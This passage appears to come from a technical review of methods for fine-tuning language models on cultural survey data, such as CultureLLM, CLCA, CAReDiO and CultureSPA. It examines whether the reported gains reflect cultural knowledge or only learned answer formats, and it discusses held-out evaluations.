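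The team trained one LoRA adapter on the data for all 18 countries and tested the model on the 260 survey questions that had seeded the process. For each country, they took the most common human answer to each question, measured the model's overall distance from these answers, and converted that distance to a score out of 100. With no country in the prompt, Llama 3 8B averaged 62.29. Naming the country raised the average to 66.22, and training raised it to 67.29. The score rose for 14 countries and fell for Germany, China, Ethiopia and New Zealand. Mistral 7B, another small open model, gained more, rising from 61.7 to 65.6.

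Reusing the survey's questions as seeds doesn't seem to have given the trained model much of an advantage, even though it was trained on similar wording. With a single seed question per topic and the same amount of data, the score was 67.28.

In another version, the prompt tells the model to consider which countries are similar to a given country and which are not. Llama trained on these answers scored 68.01. The list of similar countries matches Bolivia with Zimbabwe, India and Ukraine, an unintuitive grouping that seems to come from a survey analysis. If it does, this version does contain a little human data.

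### From a London bar to a Suzhou teahouse

People learn their culture by copying others, receiving instruction and working out what the people around them mean. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) takes this idea from anthropology and psychology. Its method, CLCA, trains a model on conversations and then tests it on survey questions, the reverse of CultureLLM.

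The conversations start from existing descriptions of social situations, which GPT-4 adapts to each of five countries: China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom. For example, Anthony becomes Kenji, and a bar in London becomes a teahouse in Suzhou. The team also generates new scenes from collections of social norms. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B then play the characters, each with a goal hidden from the other.

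The instructions for the actors also contain a short description of the country. The description of China, for example, includes "highly hierarchical, moderately collective" and "highly pragmatic". These phrases come from Hofstede's scores and the survey-based Inglehart–Welzel map, so the training material does contain a very compressed version of the test survey.

GPT-4 rates every conversation for general quality and for fit with the culture, then reviews its own ratings. The team discards conversations that GPT-4 rates as bad with high confidence. They generated each of 1,056 scenes twice and kept 509 conversations, ranging from 69 for Japan to 143 for the United Kingdom. A model then labels each turn with the speaker's intention and, where relevant, the cultural expectation behind it.

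In an example from Liu and colleagues, a 45-year-old tourist in a Chinese shopping mall asks a 35-year-old security guard for the restroom. The guard gives directions and offers to walk him there. According to the label, the offer shows the respect that Chinese custom requires toward an older person. But the guard's private goal of helping the tourist find the restroom is enough to explain the offer. Nothing in the dialogue is particularly Chinese, so most of the cultural content is in the label.

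Liu and colleagues trained smaller models to continue the conversations from each speaker's side and to state the intentions. They then gave each model 44 survey questions about social values, along with the personas of 1,000 real respondents per country. They report accuracy for individuals and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for countries. The divergence is 0 when the model's answer distribution matches the survey's and grows as the model gives more probability to answers that few people chose.

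| Model | Divergence before training | After | Accuracy before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.511 | 31.6% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.632 | 0.608 | 29.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.608 | 0.593 | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.482 | 0.488 | 44.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.596 | 0.552 | 32.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.575 | 0.532 | 32.7% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.608 | 0.603 | 32.7% | 33.7% |

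Training on conversations about restrooms and research projects changed models' answers about family and work, which is impressive. But only Llama 3.1 8B improved by a large amount, and even after training, its answers were further from the survey than Qwen2.5 7B's were before training. The model that performed best before training got slightly worse.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on both the conversations and the intentions reduced the divergence to 0.511. Training on the conversations alone reduced it to 0.570, and training on the intentions alone left it at 0.604, no better than before training. Liu and colleagues take this as support for their theory that learners need to understand intentions as well as imitate behavior. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't explain why the intention labels help only when combined with the conversations.

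The source of the conversations also mattered. When Qwen2.5 32B played the characters instead of Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 8B ended at 0.562. Fewer of those conversations passed the filter, and some mixed languages. Skipping the filter on the original conversations gave a similar result, 0.564.

Liu and colleagues did not compare CLCA with CultureLLM, CulturePark or any other earlier training method. They explain that those methods have different goals and train on the data used to test CLCA. The second reason is a real obstacle, but the team could still have compared CLCA with CultureLLM on survey questions outside CultureLLM's fifty. Their results show that CLCA usually beats a persona prompt, but not whether acting out scenes teaches a model more than rewording a survey does.

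### Text from the web, and a search for typical answers

Pham and colleagues (2025) built CultureInstruct by using a specialized language model to turn human-written text from public web pages into about 430,000 instructions with responses, covering 11 cultural topics. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *CAReDiO*, trained several models on roughly a tenth of it. On Pew's opinion questions, Qwen2.5 7B was more accurate after training on CultureInstruct than on any other dataset they tried, scoring 57.8 percent, against 55.8 percent with a prompt that asks the model to play someone from the country. On the harder form of CulturalBench, a quiz about customs and everyday knowledge, it scored 27.8 percent after the training and 36.7 percent with the prompt. With Gemma 3 27B, the quiz score fell from 48.3 percent to 18.2. The examples aren't labeled by culture, which may make it hard for a model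 to learn when to apply them. A tenth of the collection may also be too little to show how well the full dataset works.

Yao and colleagues propose a different method, CAReDiO, which they revised in March 2026. They argue that existing datasets devote too many examples to minor matters or to views that neighboring countries share. In CAReDiO, a language model writes questions and several answers for a country, scores the answers, keeps the best one, and rewrites the question to draw out more answers like it. The process then repeats.

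One score is for "representativeness". The model plays a panel of ordinary citizens, cultural experts and foreign researchers, and each member in effect rates how much answer y to question x points to culture c:

Δ = log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x)

By Bayes' rule, this equals log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x), which compares how common an answer is in the culture with how common it is overall. Suppose 90 percent of people say family is very important, both in Japan and overall. That answer scores log 1, or 0. An opinion held by 10 percent of Japanese people but only 1 percent of people overall scores log 10, or about 2.3. The formula therefore ranks the unusual minority view above the one nearly everyone in Japan holds. In practice, the scoring prompt uses a 1-to-5 rating of how representative each point is, so the actual selection may be more sensible than the formula.

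A second score, for distinctiveness, has a similar effect. It compares the text of an answer with the model's answers for 14 other countries and is higher when the answer is less similar to them.

Yao and colleagues compared CAReDiO with the earlier methods, using 1,000 examples per culture. The table gives averages over five tests: two forms of CulturalBench, Pew questions, World Values Survey questions, and open questions from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the replies to the open questions.

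| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| Role-play prompt only | 59.4 | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| CultureLLM | 59.1 | 58.3 | 68.1 |
| CulturePark | 56.3 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| CultureSPA | 55.2 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| CultureInstruct | 45.5 | 57.7 | 57.1 |
| CAReDiO | 63.1 | 62.5 | 70.0 |

These numbers come from researchers promoting a rival method, and they did not always run the earlier methods at full strength. CultureSPA, for instance, had fewer than its usual 3,500 or so examples per country. But two of the researchers also worked on CultureLLM and CulturePark, so they had no obvious reason to make those look bad. Apart from CAReDiO, the only entry that beats the one-line prompt is CulturePark on Gemma, by 0.05 points.

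### Can a model teach itself about a culture?

Training a model on cultural data it wrote itself can be criticized as circular, because the model can only write what it already associates with a country. Training on this data may then make permanent the associations that a prompt would have brought out anyway, including stereotypes.

The first part of the objection mostly does not apply to CulturePark, because real respondents supply the opinions. The second part still does, because GPT-3.5 invents the reasons. A survey can show that Arabic speakers want to make their parents proud, but it cannot confirm that they equate their parents' happiness with their own success. GPT-4 checks only whether the reason fits the survey answer. CLCA passes information from a large model to a smaller one, so the smaller model can learn something new, but only how Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 portray a culture.

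The criticism that a model learns little from its own answers applies most clearly to CultureSPA. Its training target for Nigeria is the answer that the same model gave to the same question under the same Nigerian prompt. Training on that question can do little except make the model more confident in that answer.

In response, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on three equal-sized sets of its own answers. One contained only answers that had changed when the prompt named a country, another only answers that had stayed the same, and the third a random mixture. Training on the unchanged answers improved the match for a few countries the model already suited, such as Canada and Australia, but made it clearly worse for Asian and African countries. The random mixture improved the match for all the countries, and the changed answers improved it most. The researchers interpret this to mean that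 answers that never change tend to reflect the model's biases, while answers that adapt to the country are more likely to be accurate.

The experiment shows that selection matters and that a model can improve its survey score without new human data. A simpler explanation than accurate hidden knowledge is that CultureSPA strengthens the effect of the prompt. In every selected example, the model departs from its default answer when the prompt names a country. Training on thousands of these examples would make it do so more readily in general, including on survey questions where the prompt alone had not changed its answer. Training on examples in which nothing shifts would make it keep its default answers, which seems to be what happened with the unshifted answers. The scores are consistent with this explanation, since the prompt raised the score by 3.9 points and training raised it by another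 1.1.

Amplifying the prompt's effect helps when the shifts it produces are mostly right, and on average they must have been, or the scores would have fallen. Xu and colleagues also report that the pattern of similarities among countries became more realistic. Its correlation with the survey's pattern rose from 0.87 with the prompt to 0.92 after training on the version that compares countries. This counts against the idea that the model merely exaggerates a crude division between the West and everyone else. But the same process strengthens wrong shifts as much as right ones, because nothing in the selection step separates them.

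The improvement is also unreliable. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, CultureSPA scored lower on the World Values Survey than the role-play prompt on Llama 3.1 8B (58.5 against 63.9) and Qwen2.5 7B (62.0 against 65.0), and only slightly higher on Gemma. However, they found that CAReDiO helps a model trained on data it wrote itself, although that data first needed a good deal of scoring and rewriting. Data from stronger models helped more.

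Members of a culture are better placed than GPT-4 to spot stereotypes, and two of the teams asked some to review their data. Liu and colleagues warn that their conversations may contain stereotypes and caricatures. They recruited two people per country through the survey platform Prolific and showed them five conversations each. Raters gave the Chinese and Japanese conversations 5 out of 5 and the others 4. They were less convinced by the labels that explained a remark in cultural terms, accepting 92 percent of them for Japan but only 61 percent for Germany. Some raters disagreed with each other. One called an example excellent, while another called it impossible for the culture. One rater noted that they could speak only for their own region.

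Yao and colleagues hired three people in each of the United States, China, Japan and Poland. These raters preferred CAReDiO's data, and the replies of the model trained on it, to the alternatives. This is the best human evidence for any of these methods, but the scoring guide favors replies with distinctive cultural features. Only those replies can get 4 or 5 out of 5, while a neutral reply that would suit any country gets 2 and one that conflicts with the culture gets 1. Yet someone in Warsaw who wants advice about a difficult colleague may be perfectly happy with a neutral reply.

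## Do the gains come from culture or from learning the answer format?

Some of CultureLLM's advantage over GPT-3.5 may come from learning to pick an option instead of explaining why the question is hard. Training on any multiple-choice questions could teach this. A model that responds to a German tweet with a paragraph about context gets no credit, even if a German reader would agree with it.

Adilazuarda and colleagues retested the method on four open models from 2024. They used CultureLLM's survey data and its 59 test sets, which cover its nine cultures plus Greek. They trained a separate rank-64 LoRA adapter for each culture, making six passes through the data, and evaluated it on that culture's tests. One of the models was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The other three were instruction-tuned.

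| Model | F1 before | F1 after survey training | Invalid answers before | Invalid answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 23.77 | 27.21 | 20.12% | 14.68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 30.00 | 27.98 | 21.20% | 10.82% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 40.43 | 39.22 | 11.75% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 49.13 | 48.49 | 6.8% | 0% |

Only the base model improved. The average scores for Gemma and Qwen fell slightly, which looks more like no benefit than harm, but the averages obscure large changes on some tests. Gemma rose from 27.40 to 37.15 on the Spanish tests and fell from 46.30 to 33.92 on the English ones. The instruction-tuned Llama lost 13 points on the Spanish tests.

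The Llama scores are also low. Random guessing would score about 50 on a balanced test with two options. Some of these tests are unbalanced or have more options, but a score of 24 or 30 still suggests that the model often wasn't doing the task at all.

### Answers that nobody could score

Adilazuarda and colleagues count an answer as invalid if it is nonsense or doesn't follow the instructions. In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether a German tweet is offensive, and the model just repeats the start of the tweet. The recorded prediction is a fragment of a username, which can't match any label.

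Survey training should fix this, because the survey examples have a line headed "Question" followed by a line headed "Answer", and the test prompts use the same two headings. An adapter trained on hundreds of these examples learns to put a short choice after "Answer", whichever country the survey answers came from. The rates for the trained models also seem to pool every adapter's answers to every test, since the Llama totals are exactly eleven times the number of test texts. If so, most of those answers came from adapters tested on another culture's posts.

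By a rough estimate, better formatting could explain nearly half of the base model's gain. The share of valid answers rose from 79.9 to 85.3 percent. If the newly valid answers are right as often as the others, and F1 rises in proportion, this would lift the score from 23.77 to about 25.4. Formatting is therefore a serious rival explanation, though it may not account for the whole gain.

After training, the instruction-tuned Gemma stopped giving invalid answers. By the same arithmetic, this should have raised its score to almost 46, but the score fell by a point, so its valid answers must have become less accurate. A fuller table in the same paper puts the untrained invalid rates at 13.23 percent for Gemma and 9.4 percent for Qwen, which would make the discrepancy slightly larger. The training seems to have taught the instruction-tuned models to answer in the right form while making them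 somewhat worse at recognizing offensive posts.

### The missing diagonal

If the adapters had learned about particular cultures, each should be the best one on its own culture's posts. In a grid with adapters as rows and test cultures as columns, the highest scores would then lie along the diagonal. Adilazuarda and colleagues summarize this pattern in a score they call C-DIST, for cultural distinctiveness. Let M_ij be the F1 score of culture i's adapter on culture j's tests. With n cultures,

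C-DIST = (1/n) Σ_i ( M_ii / max_k M_ki )

This measure divides the score of each culture's own adapter by the best score any adapter gets on the same tests, then averages the results across cultures. Here is an invented example with two cultures.

| | Korean tests | Turkish tests |
|---|---|---|
| Korean adapter | 40 | 20 |
| Turkish adapter | 50 | 30 |

The Korean adapter gets 40/50, or 0.8, on its own tests, and the Turkish adapter gets 30/30, or 1, so C-DIST is 0.9. Despite the high score, these results don't suggest that either adapter suits its own culture, because the Turkish adapter did best on both cultures' tests.

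A worse problem with the formula is that identical adapters would get a perfect score for distinctiveness. They would all tie for best on every test, so C-DIST would be exactly 1 even if training had no effect. A low C-DIST does show that adapters are losing to others on their own tests, but a high one can mean either that they are specialized or that they are all alike.

The instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.76 after survey training, and the base version scored about 0.78. Only the Chinese and Spanish adapters were the best on their own culture's tests. The Spanish adapter was the best on eight of the ten cultures, including Arabic, Bengali and German. On the Arabic tests, the Arabic adapter's score was only 42 percent of the Spanish adapter's. Averaged across the published grid, matching the adapter to the culture helped little. Adapters got 0.76 of the best score on their own culture's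 tests and 0.72 on the tests of other cultures.

Adilazuarda and colleagues call this cultural interference, and suggest that survey data homogenizes cultures. They may be right, but their explanation assumes that the adapters learned the cultures. If the adapters mainly learned how to answer a numbered question, there would be no diagonal either, and the adapter that had learned this best would tend to do best everywhere, much as the Spanish one did. The adapters may also have learned each country's opinions, but those opinions may have little to do with how annotators label tweets. The missing diagonal doesn't show which explanation is right, but all three count against the idea that survey answers improve content moderation in the culture they come from.

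### Adding Wikipedia and stories about manners

Adilazuarda and colleagues thought survey answers might lack context, so they tried two other sources: the Wikipedia article on each culture and NormAd, a dataset by Rao and colleagues (2024) that contains notes on etiquette and short stories about everyday behavior. In one British story, Elena texts her friend Tom before visiting and asks whether she should leave by a certain time. The question is whether her behavior is socially acceptable.

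The sources don't always cover the same culture for a given language. English represents the United States in the survey data, but the Wikipedia article is about the culture of England. Portuguese and Spanish represent Latin American countries, but their articles are about Portugal and Spain. The amount of data also varies by language. NormAd supplies 239 examples for Arabic and only 27 for Korean.

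The table gives C-DIST first and then F1 on the moderation tests, for the instruction-tuned models.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 30.00 | – / 40.43 | – / 49.13 |
| Survey | 0.76 / 29.61 | 0.81 / 39.22 | 0.92 / 48.05 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 / 35.39 | 0.83 / 36.67 | 0.89 / 44.21 |
| NormAd | 0.85 / 38.42 | 0.79 / 37.10 | 0.91 / 48.31 |
| Survey + Wikipedia | 0.78 / 31.19 | 0.80 / 37.25 | 0.90 / 46.00 |
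| Survey + NormAd | 0.89 / 40.94 | 0.83 / 40.01 | 0.94 / 47.67 |
| All three | 0.76 / 38.21 | 0.73 / 37.90 | 0.86 / 44.13 |

Llama's score after survey training is 29.61 here but 27.98 in the language-by-language results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both scores are below the 30.00 it got without training. The 27.98 is the plain average of the ten cultures. The 29.61 may come from a separate run, since a different way of averaging would probably have changed Gemma's score too, and Gemma's is identical in both places. Qwen's two scores also differ slightly.

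Llama gained a lot from NormAd. More valid answers can't explain the whole gain, because Llama's invalid rate was 11.73 percent after NormAd alone and 10.82 percent after the survey alone, while the F1 scores were almost nine points apart. The stories could have helped by adding cultural knowledge, or by giving the model practice at a similar task. NormAd asks whether behavior is acceptable, which resembles judging whether a post is offensive much more than a survey question about one's parents does. Training all ten adapters on stories from the same single country would help separate these two explanations.

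The other two models, Gemma and Qwen, scored lower after fine-tuning than before it with every combination of data. In the abstract of the published version, Adilazuarda and colleagues say that adding narratives improves classification, but only Llama did better with narratives than it had before fine-tuning.

Their claim about distinctiveness holds up better, though less generally than they state it. Survey data plus NormAd gave the highest C-DIST for every model (tied with Wikipedia alone for Gemma). Adding Wikipedia to the survey data lowered it for Gemma and Qwen, and using all three sources never raised it above the survey alone. Even for Llama, much of the rise from 0.76 to 0.89 came from the adapters performing more alike. The number of adapters that were the best on their own tests fell from two to one. On average, the adapters moved about 0.12 closer to the best score on their own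 tests, but also about 0.08 closer on other cultures' tests. On its own tests, the Arabic adapter rose from 0.42 of the best score to 0.80, while the Chinese one fell from 1 to 0.75.

Qwen reached a C-DIST of 0.92 on survey data alone, higher than Llama did with any data. This may mean that survey training produces distinct cultural adapters in some models, and that the complaint about homogenization applies mainly to Llama. Another possible explanation is that the adapters barely changed Qwen, since its scores on Bengali, Chinese, Greek and Korean all moved by no more than half a point after training. The adapters would then be nearly interchangeable, and C-DIST would be high for that reason. But Qwen's scores on Arabic and Spanish changed by about six points, so this can't fully explain the result.

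### Which controls would settle it?

The cleanest control would be to shuffle the answers, for example by randomly reassigning Turkey's fifty answers among its fifty questions. An adapter trained on this data would get the same layout and the same number of each answer, but no Turkish opinions. If it did as well on Turkish posts as the adapter trained on the real pairs, the opinions would have contributed nothing. This test would cost a few dollars, but no study of survey training appears to have tried it.

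Adilazuarda and colleagues came close to testing this by accident when they trained one adapter on the data from all ten cultures. The survey template they print has no place for a culture's name, so this adapter apparently saw conflicting answers to the same question with nothing to show which culture each came from. For the instruction-tuned Llama, it averaged 34.57, well above both the separate adapters for each culture and the untrained model. It had about ten times as much data as a separate adapter, and the ten sets of answers overlap, so the labels were far from random. Still, this was the best survey-only result for this model, and the training could hardly have taught it to tell the cultures apart.

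Pooling also works in *CoCoA* (2026), which trains models to reduce a measure of cultural bias. A single adapter for ten language settings achieved about 91 percent of the reduction from ten separate adapters. This is weaker evidence for a formatting effect, because the prompt's language may indicate which culture is relevant.

Placebo tests of this sort exist outside cultural research. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), training on a single example per task raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 27 to 97 percent, and the share of exactly correct answers from 12.78 to 43 percent. A baseline that guessed at random among the permitted labels scored 42.65 on the classification tasks. Evidently, a model can appear to improve greatly by learning which answers are allowed.

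*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) trained models to rate conversations, with each training rating paired with an explanation, random tokens, or nothing. Random tokens worked better than nothing, and real explanations worked best. CulturePark attached invented reasons to survey answers, and some of the benefit of those reasons might likewise come from making the training target longer, regardless of its content.

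Training on another country's answers is a more demanding control than shuffling, since the answers are still real opinions. The grid of adapters and tests already includes this control for Llama, and matching the training country to the tested country made little difference. More recently, in *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) applied CultureLLM's method to six open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, once with German answers and once with Mexican ones. The models then played people from five countries and answered four survey questions that were not in the training data, about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust.

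Each model got a score for how faithfully it reproduced the answers of demographic groups and the differences between them. The German adapters improved this score in 37.5 percent of comparisons for Germany and 38.0 percent for other countries, but they should have improved it most often for Germany if training had taught the models about that country in particular. The Mexican adapters improved it in 37.5 percent of comparisons for Mexico and 32.3 percent for other countries. The average change in score was slightly negative in all four cases.

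Training on Mexican data brought the models' average answers slightly closer to the Mexican average, by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on German data moved them away from the German average by 0.087. The adapters had learned their training data well enough to predict 77 to 98 percent of the tokens in held-out examples, so a failure to train can't explain these results.

Better formatting could have improved scores only slightly in that experiment. In half of the comparisons, da Silva and colleagues measured the probability the model gave each permitted option, which makes an invalid answer impossible. In the other half, at least 92.6 percent of the answers were valid. There was no average benefit under these conditions, as the formatting explanation predicts, although the tests were different from CultureLLM's.

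Training on one country's data sometimes helps with another because the two cultures have something in common. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that examples from one Arab country could raise accuracy on everyday knowledge about others, often by more than 15 to 20 percent. The gains tended to be larger between culturally similar countries, which wouldn't happen if the model were only learning the answer format. But the pattern was inconsistent, with modest gains between some distant pairs and almost none between some neighbors.

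The remaining control is to train on neutral data in the same format. Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) ran this control in Arabic in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from either of two datasets about Arab culture, and separately on 980 questions about Arabic language and grammar. They then tested all the models on 180 questions about cultural common sense from six Arab countries.

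| Training data | Average change on the cultural test |
|---|---|
| Palm (culture) | +0.3 points |
| ArabCulture (culture) | −0.4 points |
| Arabic language and grammar | +2.4 points |

Grammar training was the only kind that improved all four models. The gain is only about four questions out of 180, so it is weak evidence, and Attia and colleagues point out that grammar questions written by Arabic speakers also contain some culture. They scored this test by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the gain didn't come from fewer invalid answers. They suspect that the models lacked proficiency in Arabic rather than knowledge about Arabs. General competence in the language of the test is therefore a third possible explanation, besides culture and answer format.

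In one case from the same experiment, content clearly did matter. Training on explanations of Arabic poems improved the interpretation of Egyptian idioms by 2.3 points on average, while the grammar control lowered it by 2.4. Comparison with this neutral control made the improvement more convincing.

If answer format is a large part of what cultural training teaches, models that already follow instructions well should gain less from it. The instruction-tuned models in the retest fit this prediction, and so do the results of *The Culture Funnel* (2026). *The Culture Funnel* started with a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning and trained it further on the cultural portion of a general dataset. The reported changes on multilingual benchmarks ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 5.0 points.

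### Option order and wording

Even when every answer to a survey is valid, a model may favor the option listed first or the label "A", regardless of what it stands for. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) separated this bias from preferences for the answers themselves by presenting each question with its answers in many different orders and averaging the results. Any preference that remains after averaging is for an answer's content rather than its position or label.

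Later work shows that these effects are large compared with the cultural differences researchers want to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), reversing the options or changing the required form of the reply often shifted models' answers by more than human cultures differ. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a political questionnaire in several languages. Only one of five models was reliably further left on economics in Spanish than in English with the official wording, but four were when the questionnaire was paraphrased.

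Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing only the tone of the prompt, between neutral, friendly and combative, moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved one small Qwen model by only 0.1. For each model and question, they added up the variation caused by random sampling and by rewording the prompt, then divided the total by the spread among the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. In those cases, a single round of questions can't reliably show that a model differs from the group average.

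None of these four studies measured the effect of fine-tuning, but a before-and-after comparison that uses one wording and one order is open to the same objection. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) is a reassuring exception. It retested a survey-trained Llama 3 8B with the answer options shuffled. Scores fell by 0.02 to 0.08 from their original range of 0.78 to 0.89, a small drop compared with the gain from training. However, that model had learned to output a distribution of answers rather than a single choice.

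Training like CultureLLM's is more likely to teach the answer format, because each question has one target answer and the options always come in the same order. If "1. Strongly agree" is the correct reply to most of a country's fifty questions, the adapter may learn to favor "1". In many of the moderation tests, "1" means the post is offensive. Two adapters could then flag very different numbers of posts because their countries agreed with different numbers of survey statements, and this would look like a cultural difference in what people find offensive. Swapping the two options in the test prompts would be enough to check whether this happens.

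## Do trained models do better on questions they have not seen?

CultureLLM trained models on fifty survey questions and tested them on social media posts, so we can't tell from the disappointing retest where the transfer failed. Several teams have run intermediate tests by training on part of a survey and testing on the rest.

Papers describe all such tests as "held-out" or "unseen", although some are much harder to pass than others. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest.

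| What is new in the test | What a good score shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings | The model can match a reworded question to the original | Nothing more than a memorized answer |
| Respondents | It has learned how people answer these particular questions | Giving everyone the commonest answer |
| Questions | Something it learned from one question helps with another | A near-copy of the question in the training data |
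| Topics | Opinions on, say, family help it predict opinions on politics | Knowing how survey answers usually spread out |
| Countries | It can apply the training to a country it knew only from its original training | Answers that are similar everywhere |
| Survey | The learning isn't tied to one organization's phrasing or sampling | Questions that the two surveys share |
| Behavior outside surveys | Training on survey answers changes what the model does elsewhere | A change in answer format or general tone |

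A test on new respondents can be easy, as the Egyptian answers about political leaders show. A model that has learned only the most common answer to this question from half of the Egyptians can answer "strongly agree" for everyone in the other half and be right about 47 percent of the time. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) also splits its data by respondent, with the same survey topics in training and testing.

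The order is approximate. A new country may be easier than a new topic if the original model already contained a lot of information about that country, or if people there answer much like people elsewhere.

### Predicting a whole country's answers

Cao, Liu and colleagues held out questions, countries and an entire second survey in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. Their models never write out an answer. Each prompt asks how someone from a given country would answer a question, lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and stops where the letter belongs. The probabilities that the model gives to those letters, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as its prediction of the country's answer distribution. Training lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the prediction:

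loss = Σ P_human(o) × log [ P_human(o) / P_model(o) ], summed over the options o

If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, a prediction of 60 to 40 has a loss of 0, using natural logarithms. A prediction of 90 to 10 has a loss of 0.31, and a prediction of 99 to 1 has a loss of 1.18. All three get the majority right, but the loss rises steeply as the model becomes too sure of it. With CultureLLM's single target answers, the loss instead falls as the model becomes surer of the target.

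The team trained seven open models on 150 questions in 46 countries. The models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and none is newer than early 2025. The roughly sixty test questions come from the questionnaire's section on political participation and political systems. This topic is mostly absent from the training questions, although those do cover corruption and confidence in the government. The new countries are eight in Africa and eleven with middling economies, and Nigeria and Morocco are in both groups.

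As a control, they also replaced the country in the test prompt with another chosen at random. This should make a trained model's predictions worse if it has learned about particular countries.

The table gives results for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. The score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average, so a score of 1 means the two distributions match perfectly.

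| Test | Version | Untrained | Trained, random country in prompt | Trained, right country in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar countries | Instruction-tuned | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New questions, familiar countries | Base | 0.749 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Familiar questions, African countries | Instruction-tuned | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Familiar questions, African countries | Base | 0.768 | 0.823 | 0.858 |
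| New questions, African countries | Instruction-tuned | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| New questions, African countries | Base | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.773 |

On new questions in familiar countries, training raised the instruction-tuned model's score by 0.192, but this probably overstates transfer. The model probably started so low because it put nearly all its probability on one letter, and most of its gain came from correcting that. The base model had much less to correct. It scored 0.749 without any survey training and gained only 0.021 from it.

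When the prompt named a random country instead of the right one, the trained instruction-tuned model still scored 0.756 on new questions, so about nine tenths of its gain did not depend on the country named. Naming the right country added 0.021 on new questions, compared with 0.055 on familiar questions in African countries. The model had learned much more about how people in general answer surveys than about particular countries, and what it had learned about countries carried over less well to new questions.

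New countries were clearly easier for the models than new questions. This makes sense because a model that has seen how 46 countries answered a question has a good first guess for the 47th. Cao and colleagues also tested a simple baseline that predicts the average of the training countries' distributions, but it scored only 0.509 on the familiar questions in Africa. That is hard to believe, because a trained model scored 0.826 even with the wrong country in its prompt. The baseline score may be a miscalculation, so it is unclear how much the model improves on a plain average.

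The last test used questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. The instruction-tuned Llama's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the training countries, and from 0.613 to 0.755 for the eleven middling economies it had not trained on. Its most probable option matched the country's most common answer on 56.2 percent of questions in the first group, up from 47.2, and 56.8 percent in the second, up from 44.6. Training on one survey therefore helps with another, even for countries the model had not trained on. This test had no random-country control, so some of the gain probably comes from the same general correction as before.

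After training, all seven models averaged between 0.801 and 0.826 on the World Values Survey tests. Before training, their averages ranged from 0.613 to 0.765. Larger models did not reliably do better. The models' predictions also still varied less between countries than the real answers do. The team cautions against using even the trained models to simulate surveys, and says they are good only for predicting answer distributions. The tests do not show whether the models would give people from these countries better advice.

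### Larger datasets from the United States

The World Values Survey has too few questions to show what happens when a model trains on thousands of them, but American polls have enough. The next two studies group Americans by age, income, religion and other traits, so their results aren't direct evidence about countries, but the technical problem is the same.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SubPOP. Its training set has 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with the answer distributions of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and people who did not finish high school. They used the same loss as Cao and colleagues, but mainly trained base models. They tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different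 organization runs. The table gives average Wasserstein distances, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Other Pew surveys | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Random resample of the human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

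These are substantial gains. The trained 7-billion-parameter model did better than an untrained model ten times its size, and the improvement was at least as large on the General Social Survey as on the Pew questions. The trained models still fall well short of the last row, which shows how much human results would vary from sample to sample. More data would improve the models slowly. A random quarter of the training set produced 72 to 78 percent of the improvement, and the team estimates that reaching 0.07 on the Pew questions with Mistral 7B would take a dataset 25 times larger.

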